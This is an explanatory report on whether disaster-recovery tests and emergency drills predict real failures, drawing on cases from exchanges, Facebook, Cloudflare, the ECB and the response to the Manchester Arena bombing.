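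Rule 1004 requires each organisation to identify the smallest group of member firms it needs to keep its market fair and orderly while running on its backup plan. Those firms must take part in scheduled tests of the plan at least once every 12 months. The organisations must also coordinate their tests across the industry or their sector. The SEC gave them until November 2016, four years after Sandy, to begin coordinated testing.

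Some commenters thought mandatory testing was unnecessary because SIFMA's voluntary test already drew many participants. But the trade-processing company Omgeo reported that only 20% of the high-volume clients it wanted had joined its own voluntary exercises. The SEC accepted Omgeo's evidence and cited the low participation before Sandy. It also refused to exempt firms that had a good reason not to take part, arguing that this would make the tests voluntary again. It added that its case for the rule did not depend on whether closing the markets during Sandy had been right.

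The rule deals fairly well with one cause of the 2012 closure. The large customers who objected on the 6:30 call are the kind of firm that an exchange would have to designate, so today they would have practised on the exchange's backup within the past year. It does less about the other causes, because the SEC left most of the details to the organisations being tested:

- **Members.** Only designated firms must test. The SEC had first proposed that exchanges designate whichever firms they thought necessary, and narrowed this to the minimum necessary. It expected most exchanges to prefer a short list. They do not have to report the list to the SEC, only keep a record of it.
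- **Realism.** Two commenters wanted tests to recreate the conditions of a disaster as closely as possible. The SEC encouraged scripts based on a wide-scale disruption but did not require them, and exchanges may test in segments spread over the year.
- **Load.** A backup site need not match the capacity or speed of the main one. The test must show that a system can handle a particular workload, but it need not find out where the system breaks.
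- **Live trading.** James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, had suggested in September 2012, less than two months before Sandy, that exchanges spend one day a year running entirely from their backup data centres. A group of exchanges and other self-regulators replied that the risks of live testing outweighed the benefits, and a trading firm warned of erroneous orders reaching the market. The SEC neither required live tests nor banned them.

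Direct Edge, an exchange operator that then competed with the NYSE, also objected. It argued that the purpose of a continuity test is to see whether customers notice the switch when they are left out of the planning. The SEC disagreed because a backup plan can fail if important members are not ready for it. Sandy supports the SEC's concern, since the brokers were not ready. But it also partly supports Direct Edge's argument, because a plan that requires hundreds of firms to reprogram their systems is fragile however often they practise, and a coordinated test gives them weeks to make those changes.

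The coordinated tests are also less integrated than their name suggests. In its overview of the 2026 tests, SIFMA says the Regulation SCI test "is not an end-to-end industry integrated test" and describes it as a way for each organisation to test its own backup environment. The organisations share a date and are developing a common timeline, set of test symbols and structure. These compulsory tests can still be more demanding than SIFMA's own. In 2020, according to SIFMA, they included simulated trading days on every exchange covered by the regulation, followed by simulated clearing. But in 2012 each electronic exchange was ready on its own, and the problem was how the market depended on the NYSE and its brokers. Tests that each organisation designs for its own systems are poorly suited to finding such dependencies.

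India's securities regulator has just required more realistic drills. A circular issued on December 3, 2026 requires exchanges to start a drill at their main site, disrupt it on purpose and switch to the backup site the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEBI Strengthens Business Continuity and Disaster Recovery for MIIs*. The drill must run at least four hours of market operations, including the switch, with simulated real-life load and participation. Drills will still take place on a non-working day, and the requirement does not take effect until March 2027, so there are no results to compare with the American ones.

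### The October 2026 test

SIFMA reported that its October 2026 test was successful, with more than 90 entities taking part. Its announcement two years earlier was almost the same, also reporting success and more than 90 entities (SIFMA, 2024).

At the end of November, SIFMA's page for the industry test still showed the 2025 results, with no figures for connections or success rates in 2026. Outsiders could therefore tell that the test had happened and that SIFMA was pleased with it, but not whether it had gone better or worse than the year before, which firms had not taken part, or how many connections had needed repair. The press is not allowed to observe the test, and regulators do not take part directly, although SIFMA briefs them on the combined results.

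The industry rehearses disasters separately from its scripted tests. In November 2025, SIFMA (2025) completed Quantum Dawn VIII, a global cybersecurity exercise that simulated several different events hitting the financial sector at once. That is closer to the confusion of a real crisis than a script with two orders per security. But the script and the simulation each cover a different half of the problem firms faced in Sandy, when they had to make a hard decision about an emergency while also working out whether they could trust their backup connections.

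### Nasdaq's price feed, August 2013

On August 22, 2013, ten months after Sandy, Nasdaq's securities information processor stopped working, and Nasdaq halted trading in all of its listed shares for more than three hours. The processor collects quotes and trades in those shares from every exchange and publishes them as a single feed. Its failure had nothing to do with staff or weather.

The SEC's account of the regulation summarises Nasdaq's explanation. NYSE Arca connected to the processor and disconnected more than 20 times, and also sent it a stream of quotes for inaccurate symbols. Message traffic reached 26 times its usual level, more than the system could handle. The overload also exposed a flaw in the processor's software that prevented it from switching to its backup.

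This flaw appeared only under the conditions that made the backup necessary. A Saturday test with a few scripted orders creates almost no traffic, so the failover could have passed such a test every year with the flaw still hidden. The overload also came from a rival exchange, so Nasdaq could not have found the problem by checking only its own equipment.

A similar system did switch successfully the following year. On October 30, 2014, a network hardware failure at the main data centre disrupted the feeds that carry prices for NYSE-listed shares and for options. Their operator moved to its secondary data centre, the exchanges followed their continuity plan and connected there, and normal service resumed. Planners expect hardware failures, and ordinary failover tests imitate them well. One success and one failure are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the difference between them fits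 the earlier point about coverage, since the plan worked when the real event resembled a test.

Rule 1004 might not have caught the Nasdaq flaw, because the SEC says the performance tests the rule requires are not stress tests. Other parts of Regulation SCI require organisations to have policies for keeping enough capacity, but organisations can largely decide whether those policies include overloading a system and then trying to fail over.

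### The floor closes, March 2020

The NYSE did eventually trade without its floor in March 2020, when it closed the floor because of Covid-19 and moved to electronic trading. It had scheduled a disaster-recovery test for March 7. Practice may well have helped, but the move is not clear evidence that the scheduled tests worked.

The pandemic was a much easier test of the plan, however, because power, telephone lines and data centres kept working and firms had several days' notice of the change. In 2012 the exchange gave its brokers one evening's notice.

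## Which failures did tests miss in computing, power and hospitals?

Facebook, Cloudflare and the Tokyo Stock Exchange each built and tested backups but later suffered a long outage. Published accounts of all three cases cover both, so readers can see which difference between the tests and the outage mattered.

### Losing the whole network

Hurricane Sandy spared Facebook's data centres in North Carolina and Virginia but alarmed its engineering managers, who set up Project Storm to prepare for the loss of data centre regions (SiliconANGLE, 2016). In a storm drill, engineers take a service, a data centre or an entire region offline and observe how the remaining systems perform, which is a far harsher test than a few scripted orders on a Saturday morning.

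On October 4, 2021, Facebook's data centres all dropped off the network at once. The trouble began during routine maintenance on the company's backbone, the private fibre-optic network that links the data centres (Facebook, 2021). Engineers issued a command to check the backbone's available capacity, and the command disconnected the entire backbone. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

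A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, the lookups that turn a web address into the numerical address of a server. If one of these sites loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising its address to the internet. When only one site has a bad connection, this sends users to a healthy site instead. On October 4 all the sites lost contact at once, so they all stopped advertising their addresses. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could not find them.

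Engineers could not fix the problem remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The company had to send people to the data centres, which it had designed to be hard to enter, with routers that are hard to modify even with physical access.

Facebook had never simulated losing its backbone in a drill. Its drills removed one part of the network and left the rest running, presumably including most of the engineers' own tools. The drills could show that the company would survive losing a region, but not whether engineers could repair a network they couldn't log in to.

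The company seems to deserve little blame for this. Deliberately cutting the real backbone would have caused the outage that the drill was supposed to prevent, and a simulation would have had to include the DNS servers, remote access systems and internal tools to expose the DNS problem. A tabletop exercise might have caught part of it with much less work, if someone had asked which tools would still work without the backbone.

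### The building that Cloudflare never switched off

Cloudflare's omission was easier to see in advance. The company carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. Its control plane, the systems through which customers change their settings, runs mainly in three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon. The centres continuously copy data to one another so that if one fails, the other two should keep running.

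Early on November 2, 2023, power failed at the largest of the three data centers that hosted Cloudflare's control plane, where Cloudflare rents space from Flexential. Important parts of the control plane went down, although the other two data centers were working normally. Customers' traffic kept flowing, but for at least six hours many customers could not reliably change how Cloudflare handled it.

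Cloudflare ran critical services on a shared cluster of servers spread across three buildings. According to *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, by its chief executive (Prince, 2023), engineers had tested switching off the cluster's part of the Flexential building, each of the other two buildings, and those two together, but had never switched off the whole Flexential building.

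The rest of the building held two systems that process logs and supply customers with analytics. Cloudflare had decided it could manage without analytics for a while, so it had not duplicated the two systems in the other two buildings. But some services in the shared cluster depended on them more tightly than the engineers had realised.

Any service that a team had not yet moved to the cluster, including many newer products, also ran in the building by default. Cloudflare let teams release a product to all customers before moving it. Unnoticed dependencies were therefore most likely to build up in the part of the building that nobody tested.

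A test's coverage depends on what is running in the parts that stay on, so shutting down two buildings at once is not necessarily a harder test than shutting down one. Switching off the whole Flexential building would have interrupted customers' analytics, which may be why nobody had done it.

About two hours after the power failed, Cloudflare decided to move the missing services to its disaster recovery sites in Europe. The services were stable there four hours later, except for a handful of products, including the video upload service, that did not start properly. Cloudflare had not fully built or tested a recovery procedure for those products.

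### The same building, five months later

On March 26, 2024, the Flexential building lost power again. This time the control plane was working normally within seven minutes without intervention, except for a few services that needed manual help. Cloudflare took about ten hours to restart the building's equipment from cold, compared with roughly 72 in November.

This is a rare natural experiment because the company, the building and the type of failure were the same. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024), *Major data center power failure (again)*, Cloudflare had since moved most of its engineers onto reliability work, put all of its configuration databases on duplicated systems and installed enough spare capacity to absorb the loss of a site. It tested the databases' failover every week. In February it ran a "cut test" to check that services would move to the remaining sites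 automatically.

It is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from testing. The database work had taken Cloudflare more than a year, and testing would not have helped without it. But one improvement can be traced to the February exercise, which exposed a flaw in the Oregon part of the system that delivers logs to customers. Customers noticed nothing because a copy in Amsterdam took over. Engineers fixed the flaw, and in March the Oregon system delivered logs throughout the outage.

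The test also gave staff an accurate idea of what would go wrong. Analytics still depended on the Flexential building in March and was down until later that day, which Prince and colleagues describe as expected. In November, the engineers had been surprised by how much was offline.

The test matched the event unusually closely. In both, Cloudflare lost the use of one building but still had the other two, its European sites and all its staff. The three buildings were chosen to be far enough apart that a natural disaster was unlikely to hit all of them, but if one did, the February test would be a poor guide to the effects.

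### A setting that nobody had tried

The Tokyo Stock Exchange lost a full day of trading on October 1, 2020, after a memory card failed in a storage device. Its trading system, arrowhead, kept shared files on two such devices, and the exchange's specification called for the second to take over within 30 seconds if the first broke down. The card failed at 7:04 a.m., but the second device did not take over until engineers forced it to at 9:26.

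Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020), written by a committee of the parent company's outside directors, explains why. The two devices continually signal to each other that they are working. If the signals stop, the surviving device takes over after 15 seconds. A failing device can also send a panic message, telling the other to take over at once.

A setting called "On Panic" turns this immediate takeover on or off. The exchange had it set to off. According to the manual, this was safe because the 15-second takeover would still happen.

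The manual was wrong for the exchange's model. With the setting off, the second device would not take over at all if a panic message arrived before the signals stopped, as happened on October 1.

Before this version of arrowhead went live in November 2019, the exchange and its supplier, Fujitsu, tested the takeover by cutting the signals between the devices, and the second device took over as it should. They assumed this also covered a breakdown of the device itself, so they never tested one. In the real failure, the second device received a message before the signals stopped, which the test had not covered.

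The setting had worked in the first version of arrowhead, launched in 2010, when Fujitsu tested the 15-second takeover on real equipment. The manufacturer later changed how the device behaved and switched the factory setting to "on", but mentioned only the new factory setting in its specification. When Fujitsu prepared the second version of arrowhead, it tested the device with the new factory setting and relied on the documents for the old one. Its engineers then kept the old setting through two upgrades, partly because it had never caused a problem.

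Engineers also needed six attempts to switch by hand. The first five, which included cutting the power, transferring control and blocking network ports, failed. Nobody had prepared the right commands because everyone had assumed the automatic takeover would work.

The committee put most of the responsibility on Fujitsu. The committee's members sat on the board of the exchange's parent company and relied on facts from the exchange, so another investigator might have divided the blame differently. But they also concluded that the exchange should have required Fujitsu to test the setting because the device was so important, and that testing with a failed device might have exposed the error.

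Wrong settings also seem to have caused Cloudflare's second power failure. In March 2024, four switchboards supplying its equipment failed together, and Flexential's engineers found that the circuit breakers were set to trip at too low a level for the load. Prince and colleagues did not know when those settings were chosen. Breakers set too low can work normally for years until the current rises enough to trip one, and its load can then shift to the others and trip them too.

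### One cause, several backups

Staff at the Tokyo exchange could halt trading from the trading supervision screen, from the operations screen or, if neither was available, with an emergency order. All three methods relied on files on the failed storage device, and none worked on October 1. Staff finally cut the network connection to the brokers at 8:54, six minutes before the market was due to open. All three methods would probably have passed if the exchange had tested them one by one on a normal day.

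Flexential's building in Oregon had two separate feeds from the local utility, ten generators and a bank of batteries. On November 2, 2023, one feed went down, and Flexential started its generators while continuing to use the other feed. Nearly three hours later, an electrical fault occurred at a transformer on the site. The protective equipment shut off the power as designed, which disconnected the remaining feed and all ten generators. The batteries were supposed to last about ten minutes while the generators restarted, but Cloudflare's equipment began to fail after four.

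Prince calls some of his account "informed speculation" because Flexential had not confirmed the details. Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that staff had to restart the generators by hand, that the door access system had no battery backup, and that the night shift was security guards and a technician a week into the job. The generators came back after about an hour. Flexential then discovered that Cloudflare's circuit breakers were faulty and that it had too few spares to replace them all.

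Prince does not describe Flexential's own tests, so we can't tell from his account whether the company had checked how the generators would respond to such a fault. Starting them one at a time would not have revealed that response, because the protective equipment switched off all ten together.

The same problem affected New York hospitals during Hurricane Sandy, when floodwater disabled generators or the pumps that supplied their fuel. A generator on an upper floor will still stop if its fuel pump is in a flooded basement. As at Fukushima, start tests in dry conditions could not have revealed this weakness.

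Extreme cold can disable both a grid's ordinary power stations and the black-start plants that operators rely on to restart the grid after a total blackout. Black-start plants can start without outside power. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, the cold disabled plants of both kinds, and the state came close to needing a black start. A successful test in mild weather is poor evidence that a plant will start in extreme cold.

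### Working out what has broken

Engineers running a failover test know which system they're switching away from and that the fault is simulated. In a real failure, someone first has to work out what is wrong, and the right response may depend on the answer.

Two of the European Central Bank's (ECB's) main systems crashed on February 27, 2025. T2S, which settles securities trades, went down shortly after 8 a.m., and T2, which settles large payments between banks, went down about two hours later. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) draws on interviews with a dozen people familiar with the day and on the ECB's messages to banks. Crisis managers at the ECB and other central banks concluded that the systems' shared database contained errors. If so, switching to the backup would not have helped, because the same errors would have been copied there.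 Staff took the systems offline and began searching the transactions for the mistake.

That afternoon the ECB found that a piece of hardware had failed at one of its four sites, but the database was fine. Staff began to switch to the backup shortly before 4 p.m., finished at 5:15, and resumed settlement at 6.

The switch began after almost eight hours and took about an hour and a quarter. In the meantime, banks could use an emergency channel for critical payments, but they had to enter each one by hand, and only a few dozen went through. More than 15,000 people in Greece received welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their salaries and pensions late. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reported a significant rise in the number and value of trades that failed to settle.

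The broken component had backups, but according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, the component and the mechanism meant to cover for it failed simultaneously, which the vendor considered unprecedented. The report does not describe what tests either had passed, so the outage is weaker evidence about testing than Tokyo's or Cloudflare's. But the failover to the other site worked once staff tried it, so any tests the ECB had run of that failover would not have predicted the eight-hour delay.

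The ECB's previous payment system, TARGET2, had a similar outage on October 23, 2020, when it went down at its main site in Germany at 2:40 p.m. According to the timeline in *TARGET2 incident on 23 October 2020* (Erl, 2020), staff tried to switch to a second German site until 8:30 p.m., when they reported that this was not feasible. They then decided to move to a site in Italy and completed the technical switch by 10:30 p.m. In both outages, the move to another region took two hours or less, and most of the delay came before anyone decided to make it.

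The ECB commissioned an outside review of the 2020 outages from the consulting firm Deloitte. An ECB official told Reuters that the bank had recently finished overhauling the payment system and its crisis management along the lines Deloitte recommended. Despite these changes, it had another slow failover less than five years after the first.

The ECB's caution in 2025 is easy to defend. If the database had been corrupt, a quick switch would not have helped and might have made recovery harder. With hindsight, the managers needed a faster way to tell a database error from a hardware fault, or a time limit after which they would try the switch anyway. Managers can practise both without a live test. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator could describe ambiguous symptoms and keep the cause secret, which would put the players in much the same position as the managers that morning.

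The ECB's follow-up plan lists 20 actions, some of which concern decision-making and technical monitoring. Under a further rule change, described in *Operational matters* (Körner, 2026), the most critical banks and other participants must test their contingency connections in live operations every six months from June 2026. This should find faults in those connections, but it would not have shortened the wait in 2025.

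T2 had two more outages within a week in the summer of 2026, and PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (2026) attributes both to a software update. Even a plan that addresses a past failure well may not help much with later ones.

### Starting again

The storage fault in Tokyo overlapped with trading hours by only 26 minutes. By 9:26 a.m. the second device had taken over and staff could use their screens again, but the exchange stayed shut until the next day.

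The exchange had been accepting orders since 8:00. When staff cut the network at 8:54, the trading servers kept running, and at 9:00 they began matching the orders they already held. At 9:11 the exchange told the market that these trades were invalid. Reconnecting the brokers would have sent them confirmations of those trades. Restarting the system first would have erased the trades and orders from the exchange's computers, but the brokers' computers would still have listed the orders as sent.

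The exchange preferred to restart, and asked brokers whether they could resend their orders afterwards. The firms that said yes were all foreign and accounted for about 38% of trading by value, short of the 50% the contingency plan called for. The online brokers who served most small investors said they could not do it. A company that supplied software to many medium-sized brokers said it had never tested this and did not know whether it would work. The exchange had never restarted and resumed trading on the same day, even in its test environment. Its president decided to close for the day, and the exchange announced this at 11:45.

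The committee thought the decision reasonable. As with the decision to close on the night of Sandy, which was probably also sound, nobody wanted to try an untested procedure in live trading. The committee also thought that trading might have resumed the same day if the exchange had drawn up a restart procedure, told the brokers about it and tested it. The faulty setting caused the interruption, but most of the lost trading time probably resulted from the lack of a rehearsed restart.

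Restarting at full scale causes problems that do not occur when a system is running normally. When Cloudflare started services at its European sites in November 2023, the requests that had been failing all arrived at once and overwhelmed the services, so engineers had to limit how many they let through. In the Flexential building, engineers first had to spend three hours rebuilding the servers that manage the configuration of all the others. They then rebuilt thousands of machines, which took between ten minutes and two hours each, and some had to wait for others.

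Facebook was better prepared to restore service. During the outage, power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical equipment or caused new crashes. Its engineers brought services back gradually and had no further system-wide failures. Facebook credits its storm drills. It has no comparison to support this, but the explanation makes sense because a drill that takes a region offline has to end with bringing the region back. The drills gave staff practice at recovery even though they did not include the failure that occurred.

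A grid operator can test whether a single black-start plant will start without outside power, but it can't rehearse rebuilding a national grid without first blacking out the country. Operators in Spain and Portugal had to rebuild theirs after the blackout of April 28, 2025.

### The outages that nobody hears about

A collection of outages like these will overrepresent failures that tests missed, because when a tested backup takes over smoothly, there is usually no outage to report.

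Suppose that 200 organisations suffer a serious breakdown in a given year, and that all of them passed their latest test. The backup might fail in ten cases if the tests are excellent and in 100 if they are worthless. Either way, a researcher who studies ten well-documented failures will find ten organisations that passed a test and then went down. To tell good tests from bad ones, the researcher would also need to know about the breakdowns in which the backup worked.

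Few organisations publish cases where their backups worked. The nuclear industry does, since it counts every demand on its diesel generators, successful or not. Reuters notes that the ECB's T2 payment system was available at all times in 2021, 2022 and 2023, but the availability figure would be the same whether nothing broke or backups absorbed several failures. Cloudflare did write about its success in March 2024, but probably only because it had failed so publicly in the same building five months earlier.

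The sample is also skewed towards large outages at organisations that were willing, or under enough pressure, to explain them in detail. A company that had neglected its maintenance might prefer to blame a rare combination of events that nobody could have tested for. Prince's post is more convincing than most because he admits that Cloudflare should have caught the dependencies.

Hindsight is also a problem, because any outage described in enough detail is a situation nobody had tested, and no organisation can test every combination of settings and faults. It is fairer to ask whether the missing test was obvious and practical beforehand. For Cloudflare, which had already switched off two of its three buildings, the test was fairly obvious, though customers would have lost their analytics for a time. For the Tokyo exchange, it was both obvious and practical, since the exchange's own specification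 covered a broken device and a test environment was available. Facebook had a much better excuse for not testing. The ECB could hardly have been expected to test for a combination of hardware failures that its vendor had never seen, but it could easily have rehearsed responding to an uncertain diagnosis.

These cases therefore can't show how often tests miss things, but they are still useful evidence about what tests tend to leave out.

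| Case | What the operator had tested | What failed | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Loss of a service, a data centre or a region | The backbone linking all data centres, then DNS and remote access | Whole-network loss never rehearsed |
| Cloudflare, November 2023 | Loss of the two other buildings, and of part of the third | Services that depended on the untested part of the third building | Whole-site loss never rehearsed |
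| Tokyo Stock Exchange, October 2020: takeover | Takeover when signals between the storage devices stopped | Takeover after a device sent a panic message | Setting never exercised |
| Tokyo Stock Exchange, October 2020: reopening | Nothing; never tried even in the test environment | Same-day return to trading | Restart never rehearsed |
| European Central Bank, February 2025 | Not described in the ECB's annual report | Diagnosis, which delayed a failover that worked | Slow diagnosis and switching |

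## Do drills improve the response to real emergencies, and are the faults they find repaired?

Manchester's emergency services rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack several times in the year before a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of Manchester Arena on May 22, 2017, as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a concert. Skryabina and colleagues later asked health staff whether two recent exercises had helped them that night, and a public inquiry examined what the police, fire and ambulance services had done. The hospitals and the police had both practised for a very similar attack, but the results were very different.

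### Two exercises in March 2017

Exercise Elsa, on March 22, was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly health service commanders, who talked through two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties, and staff had to respond in real time. It used the Emergo Train System, in which whiteboards represent the scene and the hospital departments, and symbols represent patients, staff and equipment. Ambulance staff had to decide where to send each patient, and hospital staff had to sort the new arrivals and plan their care as information came in.

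Both exercises tested a new plan for sharing casualties among the region's hospitals. The plan set in advance how many seriously injured patients each hospital would take, so that ambulance controllers would not have to phone hospitals to find room. Exercise Socrates suggested that the hospitals could manage those numbers for the first two hours.

The plan for distributing casualties among hospitals was still a draft when the Manchester Arena bomb went off, 54 days after Exercise Socrates, but the ambulance service used it. One interviewee told Skryabina and colleagues that nobody would have taken that decision without the confidence Socrates had given them. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, accepted that the draft plan worked well, because casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries and staff were waiting for them. Saunders was still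 concerned about how long patients took to reach hospital.

Hospital staff also fixed problems in the weeks between the exercises and the attack. One interviewee said they had solved a few basic problems in supplying blood, so on the night they could concentrate on getting it to patients. Another had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and was certain that this changed which patients went in first. Staff improvised other changes during the response, such as treating injured parents and children together.

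### How strong is the evidence?

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that they have "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. They collected 86 survey responses between August and December 2017, 79 of them from people who had responded to the arena bombing, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Thirty-six of the survey respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The table shows some of the differences between the two groups. The ratings are averages, and higher is better.

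| What staff reported | Took part in an exercise | Did not | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their own training for the response | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Communication within their organisation | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.49 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.79 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The gap in the first row is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the 18 measures on which Skryabina and colleagues compared the groups, and it is fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. But it was the only one of the 18 differences to reach statistical significance, and it is the one we would most expect to see whether or not the exercises worked, because people who have recently spent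 a day on training will tend to say that they were better trained.

Every figure is a respondent's opinion of their own training, performance or employer, given about three to seven months after a traumatic night. Health organisations passed a link to their staff, who chose whether to respond, and nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Only 13 of the 86 respondents had been at Exercise Elsa, which had 108 participants, although some of the other participants may not have been involved in the response. Three of the five researchers declare that they worked in the emergency response department of Public Health England, the government agency that helped to test the plan, when the exercises took place. They say they were not in the teams that ran the exercises.

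The other rows, though, are not good evidence that exercises make no difference to performance. With groups this small, a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. In the comparison group, 46% of those who answered the question had also practised their organisation's major incident plan in the previous three years. Interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises did better because they were working next to people who had taken part. If so, the exercises improved both groups' performance, and comparing the groups understates the benefit.

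The same is true of the casualty plan. If Socrates persuaded managers to use it, every hospital in the region gained, including staff who had never heard of Socrates, and a survey of individuals could not detect that. The best evidence for the exercises is therefore the decision to use the plan. An interviewee attributes that decision to Socrates, and Saunders, who had no stake in the exercises, judged it a success. But it is only one decision, and we don't know how the night would have gone under the old arrangements.

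Asked directly, 24 of 28 Socrates participants said that it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of 13 for Elsa, and three of those five had been to both. One would expect a rehearsal like Socrates to help more than a discussion like Elsa, but the gap may also reflect who answered, since most respondents had hands-on roles and Elsa was aimed at commanders. Although more staff credited Socrates, it was a whiteboard exercise, and since 2016 such exercises have no longer satisfied the requirement for British hospitals to hold a live exercise, according to *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues.

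Timing may have mattered as much as the type of exercise. Interviewees stressed that Socrates was fresh in their minds and had involved a similar number of casualties. One described panicking for a couple of minutes, finding the card that listed the tasks for the role, and then working "like clockwork", but did not know whether this would have happened six months after the training. Skryabina and colleagues could not measure how quickly the benefit fades, because everyone in Manchester had practised at the same time. When an emergency happens, an organisation that exercises once a year will, on average, be six months past its last exercise.

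### Exercises that predict exercises

Most other research on health exercises doesn't measure performance in real emergencies. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) compared hospitals' scores in a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in three years scored significantly higher. Size, teaching status, years of experience in preparedness and the number of recent training courses made no difference.

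This evidence is better than asking people how they feel, because the scores were objective. But the hospitals may have learned mainly how to do exercises. Staff who have done three tabletop exercises know that the facilitator will eventually ask who is talking to the press, and they have an answer ready. Well-run hospitals may also both exercise more and score higher, with the exercises contributing little. The absence of any link with training courses counts somewhat against this, since a keen hospital would presumably send its staff on courses too.

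Reviews of the wider literature have found little evidence that would settle the question. Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022), in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, screened 6,883 titles and kept 22 articles, none of them a randomised trial. Most of the findings came from participants' own reports. Ratwatte and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of exercises and found that 17 relied on observation or on the discussion afterwards. Five used patient data, but only to measure performance in the exercise, and five did not explain their evaluation method. Ratwatte and colleagues do say that whiteboard exercises made a significant difference in a real emergency. This seems to refer to Manchester, and three of the four reviewers also wrote the Manchester study, so it probably should not count as separate evidence.

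In principle, a health service could run a randomised trial, assigning some hospitals to hold drills every six months and others every two years. But the trial would need a great many hospitals or disasters before the two groups had faced enough real emergencies to compare.

Ledbury and colleagues grouped the lessons from their 22 articles into 11 themes, such as communication, patient flow and knowing who has which role. They found the same themes in reports on real mass casualty events, so exercises do seem to expose the right kinds of problem. But an exercise can miss problems if it isn't realistic. In one of their examples, staff who only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard, or to turn on the water for a decontamination tent, may discover in a real emergency that nobody knows where the key is.

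The same lessons might also keep appearing in exercises and in real events because organisations do not act on them, which is how Skryabina and colleagues interpret the earlier literature.

### A hurricane two years later

An American hospital did act on the lessons of a drill. It held a very realistic hurricane exercise in 2009, and a hurricane came in 2011. Thomas, Burke and colleagues write in *Hurricane Irene* that the exercise closely matched the real event, and that specific actions the hospital took after the exercise improved its response.

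The two-year gap makes this case a useful comparison with Manchester. By 2011, staff would have forgotten much of the exercise, and some would have left. A repaired procedure or an agreement with the local fire service lasts longer. If the hospital did benefit from the exercise, the changes it made probably helped more than the practice did.

This is only one hospital, however, and Thomas and colleagues chose it to illustrate the value of courses in exercise design. A hospital that rehearsed for a hurricane and then had a flu epidemic is unlikely to be written about. Hurricanes are also easy to predict on a coast that regularly gets them, so a close match between exercise and event is less surprising than it would be for a bombing or a software failure.

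### The officer who could not keep up

The Manchester police had held a drill that matched their real emergency as closely as that hospital's did, and they had more than one warning. In May 2016 they led Exercise Winchester Accord, a staged attack by suicide bombers and gunmen on the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. The weak point was the Force Duty Officer, the inspector who takes initial command of a major incident. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) reports that Saunders found this officer had more to do than one person could manage, particularly in the early stages, and called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a robust response.

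According to evidence reported in The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*, firefighters reached the simulated attack an hour and a half late. Within days, John Fletcher, a fire service manager who had observed the exercise, emailed a police officer to propose a one-day course for commanders from all the services. He hoped it would help in "stopping repetition of the same learning outcomes from multiple exercises". Fletcher told the inquiry that the slow deployment of fire and ambulance crews had surprised him, but his email suggests that he had seen exercises produce similar lessons before.

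| Date | Occasion | What happened to the flow of information |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Exercise Winchester Accord | The Force Duty Officer was overloaded, and firefighters arrived 90 minutes late |
| November 2016 | Official inspection of the force | An inspector told an assistant chief constable that the Force Duty Officer could be overloaded in a terrorist attack |
| March 2017 | Exercise Hawk River, a tabletop | The officer responsible for declaring an attack had no time to keep the fire and ambulance services informed |
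| May 22, 2017 | Arena bombing | The Force Duty Officer declared an attack but did not tell the other services, and firefighters took more than two hours to arrive |

The inspection was part of a national review (Ng, 2021, *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*), and the inspector said the force needed to deal with the problem urgently. In July 2016, ten months before the attack, Exercise Sherman simulated a terrorist attack in the arena's foyer, known as the City Room, where the bomb later went off. The Independent reports that a lawyer told the inquiry that all the issues raised by the exercises had come up again, to a greater or lesser extent, on the night of the attack.

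Inspector Dale Sexton was the Force Duty Officer that night. Within 16 minutes of the explosion, after mistaken reports of gunfire, he declared Operation Plato, the national plan for an attack by armed terrorists moving through an area. He did not tell the ambulance and fire services, although the force's plan required him to because the declaration affects where their crews can safely work. By 10:57 p.m., 26 minutes after the explosion, he was struggling to fill all his roles, and people found it hard to reach him by phone.

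The fire service held its specialist crews at a station three miles away. Two vehicles with 12 trained responders were available, and they could have brought ten stretchers. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out of the City Room on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Only one paramedic was in the room for the first 44 minutes, and only three ever went in. Saunders concluded that one of the 22 people who died, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better.

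Sexton disputes part of this account. He told the inquiry that he was not overwhelmed, and that he chose not to tell the other services because he feared they would keep their staff out of the City Room. If he was right, the exercises showed the outcome in advance but not its cause, and giving him more help might have changed nothing. Saunders rejected this and found that Sexton had too much to do and overlooked the call. Two other earlier rehearsals support Saunders's view. Both produced the same breakdown between the services, and in one the officer gave lack of time as the reason.

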